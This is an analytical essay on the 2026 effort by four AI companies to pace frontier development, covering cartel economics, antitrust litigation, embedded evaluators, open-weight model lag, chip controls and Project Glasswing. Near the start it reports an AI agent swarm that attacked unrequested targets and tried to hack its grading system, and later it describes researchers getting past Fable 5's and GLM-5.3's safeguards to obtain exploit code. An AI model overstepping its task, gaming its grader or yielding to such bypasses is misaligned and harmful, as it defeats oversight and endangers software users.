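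Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the cartels. In many of those cases, a member had reported the others in return for lenient treatment. The decision to report could depend on how well the cartel was working. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report another cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

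Only six of the 81 cartels broke up mainly because of cheating. The earlier review also found that new competitors and disagreements over terms broke up cartels more often than cheating did. The vitamin B6 cartel could have lost control of the price even if every member had kept the agreement, because Chinese producers' share of the market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. The cartel gave up soon afterwards.

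### How an AI race differs from a petrol market

The software that made Germany's petrol prices visible relied on a law that required stations to report them. Verifying a rival's computing power is much harder than reading a reported price.

Petrol stations also get far more practice than companies negotiating over AI. They can change prices many times a day, so a mistake costs little and both sides can learn from it. In one typical set-up, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behaviour. At one round a month, that would take about 70,000 years. Language models need much less practice, but AI companies may get only a few chances to find out how a rival responds to a breach.

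An AI developer that secretly used its best model to speed up its own research might gain a lasting lead, whereas a petrol station can't win the market for good by undercutting its neighbour for an afternoon. Punishing a cheat is also more dangerous in AI development. A petrol price war only reduces the sellers' profits, but a developer that responds to cheating by racing again risks the accident it wanted to avoid. Suppose that joint racing is worth −5 to each developer, and that slowing down while the other races is worth −2. The developer that kept its word would then prefer to stay slow and let the cheat race. If the cheat knows this, the threat to race no longer deters it. Great danger can therefore make developers more willing to slow down while making their threats to punish cheating less believable.

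The stakes in a petrol market also stay much the same from year to year, while the reward for racing alone may grow as AI gets closer to doing AI research by itself. In the earlier example, the longest detection lag the agreement could survive fell from 13 months to 4 when that reward rose from 5 to 10. Two developers that check on each other every six months could therefore keep their agreement when the reward is 5 but break it when the reward is 10, even if the inspections don't change.

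## The AI companies' public agreement to slow down, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies said publicly, within hours of each other, that AI development should slow down. The third premise is that easy coordination is enough to make people keep an agreement. If that is true, these companies should have slowed down together over the following twelve weeks.

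### Nine hours on a Saturday

Talk of a slowdown had been growing since June, and employees of several companies made their joint statement about pacing in July. Dario Amodei's main reasons for acting were more recent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described OpenAI's July security incident as the work of a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

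The other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer.

The companies also faced outside pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Members of Congress wanted to stay in session to pass a law, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) suggested that slowing down voluntarily might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written by others.

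Berkowitz also recorded the order of events, in US Eastern time:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei published the essay, which was 3,800 words long.
- **11 a.m.** Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right." Musk had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown.
- **12:30 p.m.** Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the need to "pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
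- **7 p.m.** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

Social media made the agreement seem to come together faster than it did. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a few days later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Three companies can do that by telephone, without social media. Lehane did not mention SpaceX, so social media may have made the most difference to Musk, who could read the essay and endorse it within an hour.

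Because the posts were public, employees, investors and legislators all saw the four leaders take the same position, which makes it more embarrassing for any of them to back out. But none of the three replies contained a number, date or limit, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the agreement.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

Amodei's essay was more specific and set out three steps. The third, coordination with China and other authoritarian states, belongs with the discussion of a global pause. The first was for each frontier developer to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else,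 and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei thought government mediation would help. He also thought some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which would permit competitors to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid.

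Under Amodei's plan, companies would take longer over each model so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models do show such behaviour, so studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Embedded evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep by detecting violations sooner. An evaluator who works inside a company might notice a forbidden training run in its first week. This helps only if the companies have agreed on a limit for training runs and the evaluator can quickly tell the other companies about a violation.

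Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objected that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR can report a broken promise but can't fine anyone. This is a fair criticism of the first step on its own. In a repeated game, though, rivals can penalize a breach by no longer cooperating, and they might learn of it from the evaluators' reports.

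### What antitrust law adds to the cost

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A joint standard for testing models would probably be judged by the rule of reason. An agreement to improve products more slowly is at greater legal risk, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less.

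There are precedents for treating slower innovation as an antitrust offence. In 1969 the United States government sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled.

Good motives are not much of a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the only question was how the rule affected competition. AI companies that slowed down to prevent a catastrophe would be making the same kind of safety argument, though a much stronger one.

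The law raises several of the coordination costs described at the start. Bargaining becomes more expensive because lawyers have to approve every conversation about training schedules. Monitoring becomes riskier because a company that sends a rival its computing plans may create evidence against both. Courts won't enforce an illegal contract, so the companies have to rely on their own threats.

Private lawsuits add to the risk, because a winning plaintiff receives three times the loss. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $10, the total loss would be $100 million and the damages $300 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum.

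But a company may generally slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, as long as they have no agreement. So the companies could lawfully copy each other, much as the pricing programs did, while an explicit promise might land them in court. Copying is a poor substitute for a promise, though, when companies can't see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI can't see, for instance, how long Anthropic waited before it used a new model for research.

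An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages frontier developers from working together on safety, whether or not their fear is justified. A coordinated pause is the hardest case. The article quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company can say this publicly about itself, but once its rivals reply that they accept, a lawyer can call the exchange an offer and an acceptance.

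### Buist v. Anthropic

Something like this happened six days after the essay, on 18 September, when four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages, a jury trial and an order to stop. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers.

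As Stan explains, the plaintiffs had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They relied on press reports and the executives' public statements, and wrote that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' posts were the acceptance. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

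The plaintiffs also treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, and no waiver existed. Within two days Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without a new law or an exemption, and the day after that Lehane mentioned the weeks of earlier work.

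Easy public communication therefore gave the plaintiffs much more to quote than a private meeting would have, though a private meeting would have looked worse if it had come out later.

The suit has two obvious weaknesses. First, there may have been no agreement. Altman's endorsement could be a statement of opinion, and Hassabis explicitly left the details open. Second, the weeks of prior work look more like an agreement, but that work may have concerned only safety tests, which the law treats more leniently.

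The lawsuit's other weakness is that subscribers would have to show harm, meaning that the companies sold them a worse model than they would have had otherwise, and only six days had passed since the posts. The companies released better models in November. This puts them in an odd position, because the best defence against the lawsuit is evidence that they didn't slow down.

The case's progress since September is unclear, but antitrust class actions usually take years. The threat of damages can change what a company's lawyers allow long before a court rules.

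### An exemption, or just some guidance

Congress had considered an antitrust exemption for AI before most people had heard of pacing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It was still not law when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint. It is unclear what happened to it afterwards, but antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether there should be an exemption.

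The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this a personal opinion and noted that the president would set AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration later called this request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors from reaching the companies' customers.

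The word "broad" matters because Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. Competitors have little chance to exploit their customers by comparing safety test results, but they would have plenty if they were allowed to agree on release dates.

Many antitrust specialists think the companies can do most of what they need without an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that ordinary law can handle genuine safety cooperation and that guidance from the agencies would help.

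Such guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan they have described. One expert suggested that a standard-setting body could deal with safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for rules that reduce competition.

The Chamber chose the panel, so the panel's answers don't measure opinion among antitrust lawyers as a whole. The answers also apply to some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Shared tests and embedded evaluators probably need no exemption, but a joint limit on the speed of progress is much closer to what the law forbids. One panelist cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies may not be able to excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds. A letter from the Justice Department also would not bind private plaintiffs like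 those in *Buist*.

A law that ordered every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals. This may be one reason Amodei's second essay, in November, concentrated on legislation.

### Who would write the rules

Ferguson complained that regulation creates barriers to entry that protect established companies. Suppose risk assessments, audits and a team of evaluators cost $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it. Established companies could then afford to support the rules even if the rules made nobody safer.

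People outside the administration were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure talks about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the competitors should set the terms of the competition. Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to go public, and Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the share sale. Karpf thought the concern might well be sincere, but that this didn't matter because nobody can rely on an industry to restrain itself when its profits depend on carrying on.

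Some of Amodei's words support the critics. In the first essay, he promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Anthropic was the leader, and if every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays in front for longer.

The effect on competition depends on what kind of limit the companies or the government choose. A rule that applies only to a model more capable than any before it slows the leader and lets everyone behind catch up, so it is a poor way to protect the leader's position. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability is better for a company that has already passed that level. Size thresholds also matter, because they could exempt a start-up far from the frontier from the expensive requirements.

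Amodei has answered the charge of self-interest partly by accepting outside control. The November proposals would give government agencies or other third parties a role. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules. A company that wanted only to write its own rules would probably prefer one weak federal law that overrode state laws.

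This does not completely answer Karpf's objection. A company can sincerely want regulation and still have far more influence than its critics over what the regulation contains. But the objection is much stronger against an agreement among four companies than against a law. Legislators, smaller developers and the public can at least take part in the debate over a bill, but not in a conversation between Altman and Amodei.

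### David Sacks's dare

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was either an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, which means industry control of the bodies that regulate it.

The test is unfair to a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which may sincerely want everyone to slow down but still have good reason not to go first. Its refusal to slow down unilaterally is very weak evidence about whether it would keep a joint agreement.

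A voluntary sacrifice would still be informative, because a company that was only pretending would be less willing to make one. The size of the sacrifice also roughly shows how much a company will give up before its rivals have to do the same. Altman seemed to accept part of the challenge when he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety.

### Evaluators arrive, and so do new models

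The companies carried out the first step fairly quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

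Those terms affect the detection lag. Suppose an evaluator finds a breach after one month and publication takes another four. The other companies would learn of it after five months, which is too late in the earlier example, where any lag over four months makes cheating worthwhile. A redaction could also remove the detail a rival would need. The arrangements are better suited to informing the public about safety than to policing an agreement between competitors.

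OpenAI's decision fits a theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as working partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The companies don't have to negotiate with each other, and antitrust law does little to restrict it.

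This kind of imitation is plausible for embedded evaluators because they reduce a company's privacy somewhat but barely slow its work. A developer seems less likely to give up several months of progress to impress job applicants. The White House had also encouraged steps similar to embedding evaluators, in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence, so recruitment may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

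Capabilities kept rising in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI gave it a record 174 on an index that combines many tests, five points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is normally about four months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found the two roughly level.

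These releases show that customers saw no obvious slowdown in the first two months. That doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the companies had probably done much of the work before September, and pacing allows new models.

### The second essay

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel proposing a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. That would cover the months when a company has a powerful model that nobody outside can see.

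Amodei also announced what Anthropic was doing without a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main steps:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks and could become longer.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse.
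- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were now moving.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

Anthropic delayed training to protect the next model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

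The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can use the time to improve existing models or plan a more efficient training run. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the company delayed for safety or would have needed the time anyway. METR's staff can judge this better, and the transfer of senior capabilities researchers is harder to explain as public relations.

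### How long is a 14-day wait?

The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 was closer. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and nothing happens during each 14-day wait, humanity gains 84 days.

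Even that is generous to Anthropic, as Häggström intended, because its researchers do not sit idle for 14 days. They carry on with the previous model. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model, then work that takes *w* days with the old one would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new. A wait of *w* days therefore delays progress by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
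|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each new model made research 20% faster, the wait would delay Anthropic by about two days per generation. The delay grows as models become better at building their successors, which is sensible for a speed limit. But it can never exceed the length of the wait, so 14 days cannot slow development much, even if research accelerates explosively. The wait might have other uses, such as giving evaluators two weeks to examine a model before it helps to build the next one.

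Amodei called it an experiment and a small first step. Amodei suggested that the law impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding, while letting companies use AI for routine jobs such as filtering data.

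Häggström's main complaint was that the 14 days Anthropic will wait on its own is far too short. He also objected that it will wait 60 to 90 days only if its competitors have to as well. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the others do, and he wants the companies to stop unilaterally. In the essay, Amodei had already rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it is possible to build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

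They disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether one company's restraint would prevent it. On keeping agreements, the gap is what one would expect from a developer that takes the danger seriously and doesn't trust its rivals to wait. Amodei could reach Altman, Musk and Hassabis in a morning, and they had all said they agreed, but Anthropic still wanted a law before it would accept the longer wait.

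### The other three companies

Of the other three companies, OpenAI has done the most, with its embedded assessors and its decision to stay private for the rest of 2026. Neither step directly slows its research. Postponing a share sale may reduce pressure from investors, but OpenAI still released a new frontier model in November.

The other two showed less sign of restraint. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance, according to Constantin. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) reported Musk's prediction that SpaceX's next big model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

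Musk's prediction does not contradict his statement that Dario was right, because the four leaders never agreed on how fast was too fast. DeepMind had not promised to keep its models out of AI research for any length of time. A company that trails the leader may even think the leader should slow down first, and a six-week delay at Anthropic gives SpaceX six more weeks to close the gap.

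## Whether a group that holds together could keep others from catching up

The fourth premise is that a group can stop outsiders from catching up. Even if the four companies agreed on a speed and all kept to it, they could lose control of AI development if an outsider built a model as good as theirs. The vitamin B6 cartel lost control of its price in much the same way when Chinese producers took almost half the market.

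Easy communication makes it harder for a group to keep others from catching up. The networks that let four chief executives agree within a day also carry research papers, job offers and stolen files. A trained model is stored as a file, and one with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours.

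Outsiders can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions and training their own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House complained of secret distillation campaigns that helped foreign companies, but added that the copies did not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

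### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a useful gauge of how close outsiders are, because anyone can test them and nobody can withdraw them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag in days by taking each model's score on an index designed to compare models over time and finding when a public closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

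The size of the gap depends on when one measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Raschka found that several of the most prominent open-weight models of the past two years were two to six months behind when they came out.

Other methods mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at cybersecurity alone. It reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*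 and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Public tests may make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train models on similar questions, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a long gap, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

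All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have released. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, the company's real lead is five months.

### How long a lead lasts

A coalition that slows down uses up its lead. Suppose the coalition is *L* months ahead, meaning that outsiders would need *L* months at their current speed to reach its current level. If the coalition then moves at a fraction *r* of the outsiders' speed, they gain 1 − *r* months on it every month, and they draw level after

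*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

| Lead at the start | Coalition stops | Coalition moves at half the outsiders' speed | Coalition moves at three-quarters of their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

With the three-month lead that Raschka measured, companies that halved their speed would stay ahead for about six months. That is roughly one or two generations of models, and much less than the year or two of extra study that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk.

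The calculation assumes that outsiders make progress on their own. If they depend on distilling the leaders' models, they will slow down when the leaders do, because they will have less to copy. A company that only copied could catch up with the leaders but never overtake them. The more outsiders rely on copying, the longer a coalition can slow down safely.

### Models get cheaper to run but not to build

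Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. They identified the cheapest way to reach each score at different times over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but less than fivefold a year after two years.

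These costs cover running models but not training them, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. Other price measures show much smaller falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality were falling by about half each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Each unit of text was cheaper, but newer models wrote far more of it while reasoning.

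Low running costs make it harder to control who uses AI once a developer has published a model's weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, an attack would cost about $77 a year later. If it stayed roughly flat, like Zhu's price of a completed task, an attack would still cost about $1,000.

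Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper, so open-weight models threaten them less than it appears. Lower prices help these companies keep their customers, but they don't stop an attacker who wants a model without safeguards.

Building the most capable models is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than training, but few newcomers could raise a comparable sum. A follower can spend less, because it only has to match what the leader did some months ago and can use methods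 others have already worked out.

### Chips

Controlling the supply of chips is probably the most promising way to keep others from catching up. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs the ones that AI developers use most. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

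China is still short of computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both worked equally efficiently, a training run that took Colossus 2 three months would take Horinger about 43 months. This comparison exaggerates Chinese developers' difficulty, because they can combine several data centres or rent chips abroad.

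Those trying to catch up can also smuggle chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is about 8% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, though Malaysia is probably not the only route.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that the world can no longer stop AI by these means. Within a year of Washington tightening its controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone, something the controls were meant to prevent. But making phone chips is much easier than making enough advanced chips for the largest data centres, which the Horinger estimate suggests China is still far from doing.

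Chinese models have stayed close behind despite chip controls. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was only two months old. Better methods and distillation have probably made up for much of the missing hardware.

Hardware might matter more as AI does more of the research, because automated researchers run on chips. A company with 14 times as much computing power can run about 14 times as many automated researchers. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is a reason to expect longer leads.

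If a leader starts three months ahead of a follower and then moves twice as fast as the follower, after a year the follower will be where the leader was seven and a half months earlier. Raschka's method would report that as the gap, but the follower would need another 15 months at its own speed to reach the leader's current level. Counting back therefore understates the leader's advantage when the leader is accelerating.

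So far the gap between released models shows no clear sign of widening, and AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity. Followers can also use the leaders' released models, or open-weight ones, to speed up their own research. To prevent this, a leader would have to keep its best models to itself and give up the revenue from selling them.

The power to withhold chips belongs mainly to governments and chip manufacturers. Google designs some of its own AI chips, but neither Google nor the other three companies controls ASML or TSMC. American export controls do not stop an American competitor. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, and on 1 December it released Ergo for anyone to download. A coalition of a few states therefore has a much better chance of shutting others out than a coalition of companies, and those states could also use chips to check that everyone was keeping to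 a pause.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, shows how long one company can hold back a capability. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement to 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

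Competitors soon caught up. On 23 June, 77 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, on key benchmarks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On that schedule, the weights would have come out around 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived.

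They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But weak safeguards are hard to avoid in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to remove the developer's protections.

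Restricting a model also gives the people left out a reason to build their own. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the kind of restricted access seen with Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers also needed powerful defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools.

A restriction that outsiders could get around in under five months is not much use for keeping lasting control. Anthropic meant it to be temporary, because it expected the capability to spread and wanted defenders to have a head start. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from the spread of open-weight models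 that restricting Mythos no longer mattered, which seems too strong. A lead of a few months is far too short to keep anyone in charge of AI, but it can be valuable if people use it to fix 10,000 flaws.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict it. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, but statements from both sides establish what happened. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality,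 so it switched off both models for everyone.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and every one it tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from China. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this particular attack.

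The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology. The department's published opinions implied that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied immediately, so the government did not need to win in court to get compliance.

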